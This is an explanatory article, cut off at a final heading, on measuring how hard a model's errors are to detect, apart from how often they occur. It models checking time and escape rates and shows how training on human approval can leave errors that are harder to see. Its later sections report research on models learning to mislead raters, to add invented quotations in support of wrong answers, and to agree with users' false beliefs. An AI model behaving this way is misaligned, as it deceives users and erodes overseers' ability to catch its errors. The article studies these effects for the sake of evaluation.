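# How hard a model's errors are to detect, measured separately from how often they occur

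## Why an error rate does not say how many errors get through

Large language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, make mistakes, and people who depend on the output often check it first. Researchers routinely measure how often a model is wrong, but far fewer evaluations report detectability, a separate measure of how hard its mistakes are to find. Both matter to whoever uses the work. A mistake that the checker finds has to be corrected, while one that the checker misses ends up in the diagnosis, the accounts or the software.

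Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and a reviewer checks every answer. Model A gets 10 wrong, and the reviewer catches 9 of them. Model B gets 4 wrong, and the reviewer catches 1. Model B is more accurate (96% versus 90%), but three of its errors get through, compared with one of model A's.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, a paper on how to measure the time that AI saves, puts this arithmetic in a compact form. Let *q* be the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *s* be the detection probability, the chance that a given checker, with given time and tools, notices that a wrong output is wrong. The escape rate, the share of all outputs that carry an error past the checker, is then

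*escape rate = q × (1 − s)*

For model A this is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. For model B it is 0.04 × 0.75, or 3%.

The factor 1 − *s* is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that the checker judges correct. It is 10% for A and 75% for B. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, call it the human false positive rate. The escape rate is a share of all outputs, not just the wrong ones, so one rate can rise while the other falls. If a third model makes one error in 100 answers and the checker misses it, the false approval rate is 100%, but the escape rate is 1%, no higher than A's.

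The detection cost, κ, is the mean checking time needed to find an error that is present. In the exponential model of checking that Lijo uses, κ is the only parameter needed to calculate the chance that a check of a given length finds the error.

All of this requires a standard of correctness independent of the checker, because otherwise every error the checker misses would count as a right answer. Lijo's solution is a blind audit after the worker hands over the work. Counting the errors that happen to be found is no substitute for such an audit. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal AI model and withdrew three for errors in less than a day, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Those three withdrawals do not set an upper limit on how many of the manuscripts contain an error.

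Even in a deliberate audit, the number of errors found depends on how strict the audit is. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 565 clinical notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's notes from the consultation. AI reviewers proposed candidate errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute them. The second group upheld 9.3% of a sample of candidates under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one, with the same model, evidence and settings. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure, depending on the standard. Comparing two escape rates therefore means little unless the same audit produced both.

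### The checker and the time available

The probability of detecting an error depends on how the reader checks for it. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft, a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, finds two wrong figures, fixes them and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The same errors therefore have a detection rate of 100% with the first analyst and zero with the second.

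Lijo also ran an experiment of this kind in which an AI reviewer compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When told the drafting model's true error rate, the reviewer let no wrong figures through. When given a rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. Lijo attributes the whole difference to the reviewer's reduced effort.

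Detection also varies widely between checkers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) compares AI systems that review scientific papers by testing them on planted errors. In a set of astrophysics papers, the best system detected 82.2% of the planted general issues, while two openly available reviewers specialised in machine learning detected at most 2.3% of the planted errors. On machine-learning papers, their own field, those two detected 1.7% and 2.8%. Almost every system detected more errors as they went from subtle to blatant, but the weakest reviewers still missed nearly all the blatant ones.

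Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, found a similar spread on 40 answers to competition-level mathematics problems. Raters saw each question and answer without an explanation and judged whether the answer was correct. Three AI raters that had to respond immediately were right 55.0% of the time on average. When the same three could reason first, they averaged 85.0%, close to the 83.6% scored by a group of undergraduates.

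In the opening example, if A's reviewer was a specialist with an hour and B's was a novice with five minutes, the gap in detection may have nothing to do with the models. To attribute it to the models, an evaluator has to give both sets of output to comparable reviewers with the same time limit and tools.

### Severity and calibration

Detectability is different from severity, which is the harm an error does if no one catches it. In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) contrast a slip in a practice algebra problem with a wrong medication dose. They weight each question by how severe a failure would be, which they derive by asking AI judges which failures in a group of four would have the greatest and the least consequences. Four of the 20 models they tested answered between 60.4% and 61.0% of the answerable questions correctly, yet their severity-weighted scores ranged from 0.73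 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of that gap comes from how readily each model declines to answer. The benchmark has no checker, so the gap does not reflect whether a user would have noticed a wrong answer.

The blog post *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost* plots how serious an error is and how much work it takes to check the output on separate axes. Image generation is usually low on both, since little depends on the picture and a glance is enough to judge it. The trouble arises when errors are serious and checking takes a lot of work.

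Expected harm depends on the error rate, the chance that an error is missed, and the severity of the errors that escape. If A's one escaped error takes ten hours to fix and B's three take ten minutes each, B is the better model to use despite its higher escape rate. Multiplying the three averages together understates the harm when the most harmful errors are also the hardest to find.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. A model that gives 90% confidence for each of 100 answers and gets 90 right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the ten wrong answers. Confidence is more useful when it is lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones. Ahuja (2026) calls this property "detectability" in *The Checking Problem*, which is a narrower use of the word than the one here.

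Ahuja tested AI tools on the kind of document work that financial firms do. Reviewers had to check everything if a tool stated no confidence. When the tools had to cite sources and state a confidence, the share needing review fell to 49%, and the remaining errors stayed within a 1% tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Informative confidence can therefore show a checker where to look, but it does not guarantee that the checker will recognise the error. The confidence is also often uninformative. When the tools summarised real filings, their stated confidence separated right from wrong statements barely better than chance.

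Zhu and colleagues reworded a model's least confident answers to sound uncertain, then measured how well raters could tell right answers from wrong ones, using a balanced score from 0 to 1. The gain was typically below 0.02, and hedging every answer usually worked about as well as hedging selected ones. They attribute this to models' confidence often being a poor guide to whether their answers are wrong.

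### Why a checker's accuracy misleads

Zhu and colleagues point out that how often checkers reach the right verdict is a flawed measure of detectability. If a model is right on 90% of questions, a rater who accepts every answer without reading anything is 90% accurate but has a detection probability of zero.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a remedy. The theory splits a checker's performance into sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones, and bias, the readiness to approve or reject at a given level of suspicion.

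Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that the checker rejects and *F* the share of right outputs that the checker also rejects. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

*d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)*  and  *c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]*

*Z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. A higher *d′* means the checker is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones. A positive *c* means the checker leans towards approval, and a negative *c* means the checker leans towards rejection. The table applies the formulas to four invented checkers, who each read 100 outputs, 10 of them wrong.

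| Checker | Wrong outputs caught (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Accuracy | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | none | always approves |
| Lenient | 5 | 2 | 93% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Strict | 9 | 21 | 78% | 2.0 | −0.3 |
| Discerning | 9 | 2 | 97% | 3.3 | 0.4 |

The lenient and strict checkers are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differ only in how readily they reject an answer. The strict checker lets through one error for every five that the lenient one lets through, yet has much lower accuracy. If the checkers were ranked by accuracy, the strict one would come last, behind the person who reads nothing.

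A tendency to approve can be useful. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system. In that model, a readiness to accept improves results when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt them when it is less accurate. This bias is difficult to measure because it can shift while other measures look stable. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a theme was present in a set of words. Those who received an AI recommendation accepted a theme on less evidence than those who worked alone, although neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly.

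Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift in bias toward rejection. They had AI overseers judge restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error. Each recommendation came with an account of how it had been checked, and the researchers varied how detailed that account was. The share of errors caught stayed between 99.3% and 100% across five overseers. But as the accounts grew longer, the most susceptible overseer went from wrongly rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to wrongly rejecting 96%. Its detection rate alone would make it look flawless, even though it is close to useless.

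Checkers may miss more of one model's errors than another's because the errors are harder to recognise, or because the model's output makes checkers more willing to approve answers, right or wrong. Distinguishing these explanations requires counting both the right answers they reject and the wrong answers they approve.

### Training on human approval

The way developers train models is one reason to suspect that errors could become harder to detect as models improve. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the process, which starts with a model that can already follow instructions. People first compare or rate its outputs. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, because asking a person about every output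 would cost too much. Finally, the original model generates many new outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

Correctness affects this loop only through the raters' judgement. Wen and colleagues distinguish three things: what is correct, as experts with no time limit would establish it; what a person under time pressure approves; and what the reward model predicts that person would approve. The three agree as long as the person catches the errors. When the person misses one, the wrong output can earn the same reward as a right one. Lambert adds that the preferred answer in the training data is often just the best of those offered, and that all of them may be wrong.

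RLHF is also only part of how developers now train models. Lambert lists it alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where answers can be checked automatically. AI systems also supply some of the preference ratings, and the mix of human and AI ratings in the latest models is not public. An effect of human approval found in a small experiment may be weaker or absent in a model that also learned from automatic checks.

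The first question this raises is whether researchers can measure detectability separately from the error rate well enough to compare models. Zhu and colleagues argue that detectability should count as a dimension of quality alongside accuracy, and observe that there is no standard measure of whether a model's explanations help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The second question is whether training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to spot. A rise in the false approval rate after such training would be evidence that it does, but users could still be better off if the error rate fell enough to lower the escape rate.

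## A model of how long to check and what gets through

People who expect few errors have reason to check less, so the escape rate depends on how much they check as well as on the errors. Lijo models this choice for a worker who checks an AI draft before handing it over. In this model, making errors easier to find lowers the escape rate. A more accurate AI tool reduces checking time but does not lower the escape rate until it is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile.

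### The chance of finding an error

Suppose a draft contains an error and the worker checks it for *V* minutes. Lijo assumes that the chance of finding the error in that time is

*s(V) = 1 − exp(−V/κ)*

where κ is the detection cost. If κ is 5 minutes, a five-minute check finds the error 63% of the time, a ten-minute check 86% and a fifteen-minute check 95%. If κ is 20 minutes, the same three checks find it 22%, 39% and 53% of the time.

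The formula comes from search theory, which the mathematician Bernard Koopman and colleagues developed for the US Navy's antisubmarine research group during the Second World War (Richardson, 1986, *Search Theory*). Engler (1970) derives it in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*. A ship searches an area *A* for a stationary target, following no plan, and effectively covers a strip of width *W*. If its path, of length *L*, is divided into *N* short independent stretches, the ship has a chance *WL/(NA)* of finding the target on each one. The chance that it misses on all of them is therefore (1 − *WL/(NA)*) to the power *N*, which approaches exp(−*WL/A*) as *N* grows.

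The chance of success never quite reaches 100%, because a random path keeps crossing water the ship has already searched. For a reader checking a draft, time replaces distance, and κ is the time it takes to read one draft's worth of text, counting any lines read more than once. Someone who reads every line once, in order, can do better than the formula.

### The best time to stop

Lijo's worker faces a simple set of costs. A draft contains at most one error that matters. If the worker finds it, the repair takes *R* minutes and leaves the draft sound. If the worker misses it, it costs *c* minutes later, often of someone else's time. The worker decides in advance how long to check and tries to keep the expected total as low as possible. Leaving aside the time spent instructing the tool and waiting for it, that total is

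*V + q × [s(V) × R + (1 − s(V)) × c]*

Another minute of checking costs one minute, but it might find an error, which would save *c − R* minutes. At the start, the chance that the next minute finds something is about *q/κ*. After *V* minutes it has shrunk by a factor of exp(−*V/κ*), because the worker has probably already found any error that was there. The worker should stop when the expected saving from the next minute has fallen to one minute:

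*(q/κ) × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R) = 1*

Solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

*V\* = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)*

If the error rate is at or below *q†*, even the first minute of checking is not worthwhile, so the worker should not check. Above *q†*, the escape rate is *q* × exp(−*V\*/κ*). Substituting the best checking time gives *q × (q†/q) = q†*.

The error rate cancels out. The worker keeps checking until the chance of an undiscovered error is too small to justify another minute, and that threshold depends only on κ, *c* and *R*. A less reliable draft takes longer to reach the same threshold.

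Lijo presents this as a new reading of an old result and traces the mathematics to Koopman (1957), who asked how to divide a limited search between regions of sea. In the solution Engler sets out, a region receives effort only if the target is likely enough to be there, and *q†* is the same kind of threshold for a single draft. Another precedent, *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* (1992), uses random search to find the factory inspection speed that best balances the cost of time against the cost of errors.

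### What happens when errors become harder to find

The table assumes that repairing an error takes 10 minutes and that an error that escapes loses 600 minutes, or ten hours. It shows the best checking time and its consequences for several combinations of how often errors occur and how hard they are to detect.

| Detection cost (κ) | Error rate (*q*) | Best checking time | Escape rate | False approval rate |
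|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 min | 10% | 12.3 min | 0.85% | 8.5% |
| 5 min | 1% | 0.8 min | 0.85% | 85% |
| 5 min | 0.5% | none | 0.5% | 100% |
| 20 min | 10% | 21.6 min | 3.4% | 34% |
| 20 min | 5% | 7.8 min | 3.4% | 68% |
| 40 min | 10% | 15.5 min | 6.8% | 68% |

With κ at 5 minutes, cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves 11.5 minutes of checking per draft without changing the share of drafts that go out with an error. Every tenfold fall in the error rate saves 2.3κ minutes, as long as the error rate stays above *q†*. Lijo points out that this is hard to see from accuracy scores. Where *q†* is below 0.1%, going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy saves as much checking as going from 90% to 99%.

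By contrast, when κ rises from 5 to 20 minutes and the error rate stays at 10%, the worker checks for about nine minutes longer and still lets through four times as many errors.

Suppose a developer replaces a tool that has an error rate of 10% and a κ of 5 minutes with one that has an error rate of 5% and a κ of 20 minutes. The new tool is worse overall, even though it makes half as many mistakes and the worker's best checking time falls from 12.3 to 7.8 minutes. The escape rate quadruples, and the expected total time lost to checking, repairs and escaped errors rises from about 18 to about 28 minutes per draft.

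Checking time is also a poor guide to how detectable errors are, since a short check can mean either that errors are easy to find or that they are too hard to find to justify a longer search. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time rises with κ until κ is about 22 minutes, then falls, reaching zero when κ is 59 minutes.

The false approval rate rises from 8.5% to 85% between the first two rows of the table because the worker spends less time looking for errors. The errors are equally hard to find in both rows, so a comparison of two models has to hold checking time constant.

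### Busy checkers and costs that fall on others

Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, derived much the same rule a few months before Lijo, for a team whose reviewers have a queue of other work. Their reviewer first glances at each draft and estimates its risk from signs such as vague citations, missing calculations or unusual confidence. Drafts below a threshold go through unread, and the rest get a review whose length grows with the logarithm of the estimated risk. The threshold rises with the cost of the reviewer's time and falls with the cost of an escaped error. (Bartolucci and Vivo also use the letter κ, but for the rate at which review removes errors, the inverse of the detection cost.)

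Each minute of review delays any other tasks that are waiting, so a busy reviewer has good reason to let more through. In one of the worked examples, risky drafts become more common, which lengthens reviews and adds rework. The reviewer then reads only drafts with an estimated risk above about 33%, up from about 11%. Under this rule, a wrong draft with none of the usual warning signs gets a low risk estimate and may go unread, even if a few minutes of reading would have exposed the mistake.

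Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that no amount of review will catch. In their general formula, the chance of missing an error falls with review time towards a floor, whereas in Lijo's it falls towards zero. The difference matters if some of an AI model's errors are ones a particular checker cannot detect even with more time, such as a false claim about a source the checker cannot open.

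Lijo's worker weighs the full loss from an escaped error, including the part that falls on other people, but real checkers may not. If the worker in the example counted only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold would rise from 0.85% to 10%. At an error rate of 10%, the worker would skip checking, and the escape rate would be 10% rather than 0.85%.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this conflict of interest in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker chooses whether to hand a task to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking the result, while the employer has its own stake in success and failure. They prove that tiny differences in checking ability can change how a worker works, for instance from checking the AI's output to passing it on unchecked. Access to AI can therefore make strong checkers more valuable to the employer and weak ones less valuable, even if every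 worker acts rationally. The loss in value among weak checkers depends on the conflict of interest, because access to AI never makes the outcome worse in their model when worker and employer want the same things.

### Trusting the model too much

So far the worker has known the true error rate. Suppose instead that the worker believes it is *m* times lower than it is. In Lijo's model the worker then checks for κ ln *m* fewer minutes, and *m* times as many errors escape. Once the cost of those errors is included, each draft takes longer by

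*κ (m − 1 − ln m)*

minutes than it would have with an accurate belief.

With κ at 5 minutes, a true error rate of 10% and a believed rate of 1%, the worker checks for less than a minute instead of 12.3 minutes, and the escape rate rises from 0.85% to 8.5%. The worker appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, including time not spent on repairs, but the expected total is 33.5 minutes higher. If the believed rate is below *q†*, the worker does not check at all, and *q/q†* replaces *m* in the formula.

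Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. In the same example, a worker who believes the rate is ten times higher than it is loses only about 7 minutes per draft to unnecessary checking. Lijo advises erring "in the paranoid direction".

Only the exact size of the loss depends on the exponential formula. For any detection curve, the value of another minute of checking is proportional to the believed error rate, so lowering that belief can never make a longer check worthwhile. Too much trust therefore leaves checking time the same or shorter and the escape rate the same or higher. Users of a persuasive AI model can miss even errors that are easy to recognise, because they may stop looking for them.

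### How many clean audits justify not checking

A worker can safely stop checking once the error rate is below *q†*, but has to establish that it is. Suppose an auditor examines *k* drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − *q*) to the power *k*. To rule out an error rate above *q†* with 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less at *q†*, which requires about

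*k ≈ 3/q†*

clean audits. For a *q†* of 0.85%, the exact number is 352. All 352 drafts have to come from the same kind of task, and all of them have to be free of errors.

With κ at 20 minutes, *q†* is 3.4% and 87 clean audits are enough. Fewer audits are needed when errors are harder to find, because checking then stops being worth the time at a higher error rate. Meeting the rule shows only that checking takes more time than it saves, not that the work is free of errors.

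The rule also works only if the audit finds every error. If the auditor catches only half of them, 352 clean audits show only that the error rate is below about 1.7%, twice the intended limit. Errors that are hard for ordinary checkers to spot may be hard for auditors too, so a clean record can be weaker evidence of a low error rate when an AI model's mistakes are hard to spot.

### A test on AI reviewers

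Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested parts of the model. The nine figures in each brief were revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. Each draft was either correct or contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong period or two transposed digits. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and an error that got through as 10 hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

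Lijo first fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught none of the planted errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The first lookup helped the most, and an exponential curve fitted the results better than a straight line.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how many lookups to make, the average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of the error rate, as the checking model predicts. The checking model also predicts that individual reviews will use gradually more lookups, but 96% of them used either none or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, about three-quarters of reviews used none; at 5%, just over half used all nine; and from 10% upwards, all of them did. The reviewer seems to have compared a full check with no check and ignored the options in between, although a single lookup would have been slightly better than either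 at 2% and 5%.

Over-trust had the expected effect. In the test with the understated error rate, 12 of the 40 drafts (30%) were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that the rate was 3%. The reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 9 of the 12 faulty drafts went out with a wrong figure, which was 22.5% of all briefs. By the time values in its instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of lost time later.

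A warning to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the reviewer described the rate as unverified and then checked nothing. The reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so the error got through only when it looked at no such line.

This is good evidence that a false error rate can make an AI reviewer careless, but weaker evidence of how checkers decide for themselves. The instructions listed the costs, and the stated error rate of 3% was below the 4.5% at which a full check is worthwhile, so skipping the check was the better choice given what the reviewer was told. The experiment also covered only one reviewer model and one kind of task, in 540 sessions.

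Claude Haiku 5.5, the AI model that drafted the briefs, made no errors of its own in 140 drafts. If the drafts are independent, its error rate is below 2.1% with 95% confidence. That is under the audit rule's 4.5% threshold, so skipping the review would have been reasonable. With no natural errors in the drafts, Lijo could not compare them with the planted ones. Natural errors may be harder to catch.

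### Which results survive other assumptions

The constant escape rate is the most striking result, but it is also among the least well supported. Lijo's experiment could not test it, because nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. At error rates of 10% and above, the reviewer checked everything and no errors escaped, whereas the formula assumes that the search is never complete.

The result also depends on the shape of the detection curve. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, called the exponential form fairly realistic for many military searches but saw "definite drawbacks" elsewhere, and extended Koopman's method to other curves. Lijo tried one curve in which an error becomes less likely to turn up as the search goes on and another in which it becomes more likely. With both, checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the escape rate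 changed with the error rate. In 11 of the 12 comparisons, over-trust made the work both faster and worse, and in the other it made the work neither slower nor cleaner.

When some errors are easy to find and others are hard, the share found no longer follows a single exponential curve over checking time. Richardson describes work on the equivalent problem in search, where the detection rate is itself uncertain. If half of a model's errors take 2 minutes to find on average and the other half take 38, the overall mean is 20 minutes. A ten-minute check then finds 61% of the errors, compared with 39% if every error had a κ of 20. An hour-long check finds 90%, compared with 95% if every error had a κ of 20. Using only the mean would give the wrong figure in both cases, so evaluators have to measure detection at several checking times.

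Changing how the worker checks has a milder effect. If the worker stops at the first error instead of always using the full time, the escape rate in Lijo's example is 0.84% at an error rate of 2%, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. Slightly more errors therefore get through when the AI model is more accurate.

The model also leaves out false alarms, drafts with several errors, and repairs that introduce new errors. False alarms add time without changing the escape rate, so including them would not undo the over-trust result, but would make checking less worthwhile than the formulas imply.

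Lijo collected no data on people. Human checkers do not usually know the error rate or how serious a missed error would be, and they may become worse at spotting errors when errors are rare, which the model does not allow for. The model's two most important predictions for detectability, both of which Lijo lists as untested, are that escapes stay level as AI models become more accurate and that making outputs easier to verify reduces both escapes and total time.

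## Why training on approval could leave the errors that are hardest to see

Lijo's model takes the detection cost as given, but training could change it. A model's errors could become harder to find in three ways as the model improves.

Selection, greater capability and persuasion could each make the remaining errors harder to detect. Raters reject the errors they notice, so training makes those errors rarer and leaves the ones they miss. A stronger model answers the easier questions correctly, so it fails mainly on harder ones, where a checker may struggle too. The model may also learn to present wrong answers more convincingly.

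Only persuasion requires the model to change how an error looks. Under selection and capability, each kind of error can be as easy to find as before, and average detection falls because the easily found kinds have become rarer. Capability doesn't depend on human approval, so errors could become harder to find even in a model that no person had ever rated. A fall in detection from an older model to a newer one therefore doesn't show that training on approval caused it.

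### Selection: raters remove the errors they notice

RLHF usually includes a brake. The developer trains the model to earn a high reward but subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let *π₀(y)* be the chance that the starting model produces output *y*, *π(y)* the chance after training, and *r(y)* the reward. Training looks for the *π* that maximises

*Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)]*

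The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the price of drift. *EXACT* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Setting the derivative for each output to zero, while keeping the probabilities adding up to 1, leads to

*π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z*

where *Z* is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the frequency of each output by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as an update of beliefs, with the starting model as the prior and the reward in the role of evidence.

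Suppose the reward for an output is the chance that a rater approves it. On some question, 70% of the starting model's answers are correct, and the rater always approves them, so their reward is 1. Another 20% contain visible errors, which the rater catches 90% of the time, so their reward is 0.1. The remaining 10% contain hidden errors, which the rater catches 10% of the time, so their reward is 0.9.

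With 1/β = 3, the multipliers are exp(3) ≈ 20.1 for correct answers, exp(0.3) ≈ 1.35 for visible errors and exp(2.7) ≈ 14.9 for hidden errors. Multiplying each by its starting share gives 14.06, 0.27 and 1.49, and dividing these by their total of 15.82 gives the new shares. The table also shows results for weaker and stronger training.

| Training pressure (1/β) | Correct | Visible errors | Hidden errors | Error rate | Mean detection probability | Escape rate |
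|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 70% | 20% | 10% | 30% | 63% | 11% |
| 1 | 80.3% | 9.3% | 10.4% | 19.7% | 48% | 10.3% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 1.7% | 9.4% | 11.1% | 22% | 8.6% |
| 10 | 95.0% | under 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% | 10% | 4.5% |

At 1/β = 3, training has removed more than nine in ten of the visible errors but hardly any of the hidden ones. The error rate falls by almost two-thirds, from 30% to about 11%, while the share of answers with an undetected error falls by only about a fifth, from 11% to 8.6%. Users are better off than before training, but by much less than one would expect from the fall in the error rate.

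In any example like this one, training must lower the mean detection probability of the errors. If the rater catches an error with probability *s*, the error's reward is 1 − *s*, and training multiplies its share of the wrong answers by a factor proportional to exp(−*s*/β). This factor is smaller for errors that are easier to catch.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version. For any trait of an output, the change in its average equals the covariance between the trait and the exponential weight, divided by the average weight. Applied to the wrong answers alone, with *s* as the trait, this becomes

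*change in mean s = Cov(s, exp(−s/β)) / E[exp(−s/β)]*

The covariance is negative unless *s* is the same for every error, because the weight falls as *s* rises. In the example, dividing the covariance of −0.120 by the average weight of 0.292 gives a drop in mean detection of 0.41, from 0.63 to 0.22. As 1/β increases, the mean falls at a rate equal to the variance of *s* among the remaining errors. It therefore falls fastest when some errors are obvious and others are nearly invisible.

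This proof assumes that the reward for a wrong answer depends only on how likely the rater is to catch the error. Real raters also respond to tone, length and clarity. If hidden errors mostly appeared in answers that raters disliked for other reasons, mean detection could rise.

The result holds for each question separately, but may not hold across questions. Suppose a model always gets question A wrong, and the rater catches those errors 90% of the time. It gets question B wrong half the time, and the rater catches those errors 10% of the time. Training cannot reduce errors on A, because the model never gives a right answer that training could favour, but it does reduce errors on B. The mean detection rate for errors across the two questions therefore rises slightly, from 63% to 66% at 1/β = 3.

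Selection can build up over several rounds of training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that training *k* times, starting each round from the previous round's result, is equivalent in theory to a single round with β divided by *k*. Three mild rounds at 1/β = 1 would end up in the same place as one round at 1/β = 3. In the paper's experiments, the two methods reached similar scores from the reward model, but the repeated rounds did significantly better on the true reward. The formula describes an ideal end point, while actual results also depend on the path that training takes.

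The same thing can happen without any training. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for a system that writes several drafts and keeps the one with the highest reward. If the system in the example wrote two drafts and kept the better-scoring one, its error rate would fall from 30% to 9%, and mean detection would fall from 63% to 46%.

### Capability: stronger models make fewer crude mistakes

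In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 AI models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then judge whether the solutions were correct. To compare how well the models detected errors, the researchers used only problems that every model got wrong at least once. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions from a weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a much stronger one, Qwen3-32B. In all three subjects, nearly every checker missed a larger share of the errors made by stronger models.

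Harder questions do not seem to be the main reason. As problems got harder, checkers rejected more of the right answers, often because they compared them with a wrong answer they had worked out themselves, but the share of wrong answers they caught showed no consistent trend. The kind of mistake changed with the strength of the model. Weak models often contradicted themselves, while strong models tended to make an early slip and then reason consistently from it. An AI judge that looked for surface-level errors found fewer in stronger models' work.

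This can cancel much of a stronger model's advantage once someone checks the work. On maths problems that the models solved 70–80% of the time on average, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered out the answers it judged wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points.

The models in this comparison differ in training as well as strength, so selection and persuasion may account for part of the fall. The checkers were also all AI models, and a person might find it easier or harder than they did to recognize that a coherent argument is wrong.

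### Persuasion: the same mistake becomes more convincing

Wen and colleagues argue that training on approval can teach a model to persuade, because the answers that earn high reward are not always correct. People tend to overlook subtle errors and to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long. A reward model trained on their ratings can inherit those weaknesses. If persuasive answers earn more reward than correct ones, the trained model may learn to argue well for a wrong answer instead of finding the right one.

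This makes errors harder for people to find only if the rhetoric persuades people as well as raising the reward model's score. A model trained on those scores may instead learn to exploit quirks specific to the reward model. Wen and colleagues give the example of an earlier summarising system whose barely readable summaries scored well on an automatic metric, though a person would reject them at once. They expected that training against a reward model built from human ratings would find weaknesses that people share, and they tested this with human judges.

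Under the reweighting formula, training can make a model's mistakes more persuasive if the starting model already has a more convincing way of making them. Suppose that when the starting model makes a certain mistake, it states it plainly 99% of the time, and the rater catches 90% of these plain mistakes. The other 1% of the time, it adds an invented quotation as support, and the rater catches only 10% of these. At 1/β = 3, training raises the share of these mistakes that come with an invented quotation from 1% to 10%. At 1/β = 10, the share rises to 97%. If the starting model never invented quotations, the share would stay at zero.

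An evaluator can distinguish persuasion from selection by comparing outputs from before and after training that contain the same mistake. Persuasion lowers the probability that the mistake is detected, which selection alone would not change.

Shapira and colleagues measured a related case, agreement with a user's false belief. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the model agree with the user more often, and the effect grew with the number of replies to choose from. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might reward such replies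 because agreement can seem more supportive, or because the rater may share the user's misconception, in which case the rater has missed the error.

In *The Policy Cliff*, Xu (2025) argues that a shift towards persuasion can be sudden. Without a penalty for drift or some other smoothing, training settles on whichever style of answer gets the highest reward. If an honest style and a persuasive but wrong one get nearly the same reward, a tiny change in the reward model can switch the trained model from one to the other. Xu proves that entropy regularisation, which rewards a model for keeping its outputs varied, makes behaviour change smoothly with the reward, though the model then pursues the reward less well. Xu interprets the results of Wen and colleagues as a sudden shift of this kind, but Wen and colleagues compared the model only before and after training, so their data fit a gradual change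 equally well.

### When raters cannot see everything the model did

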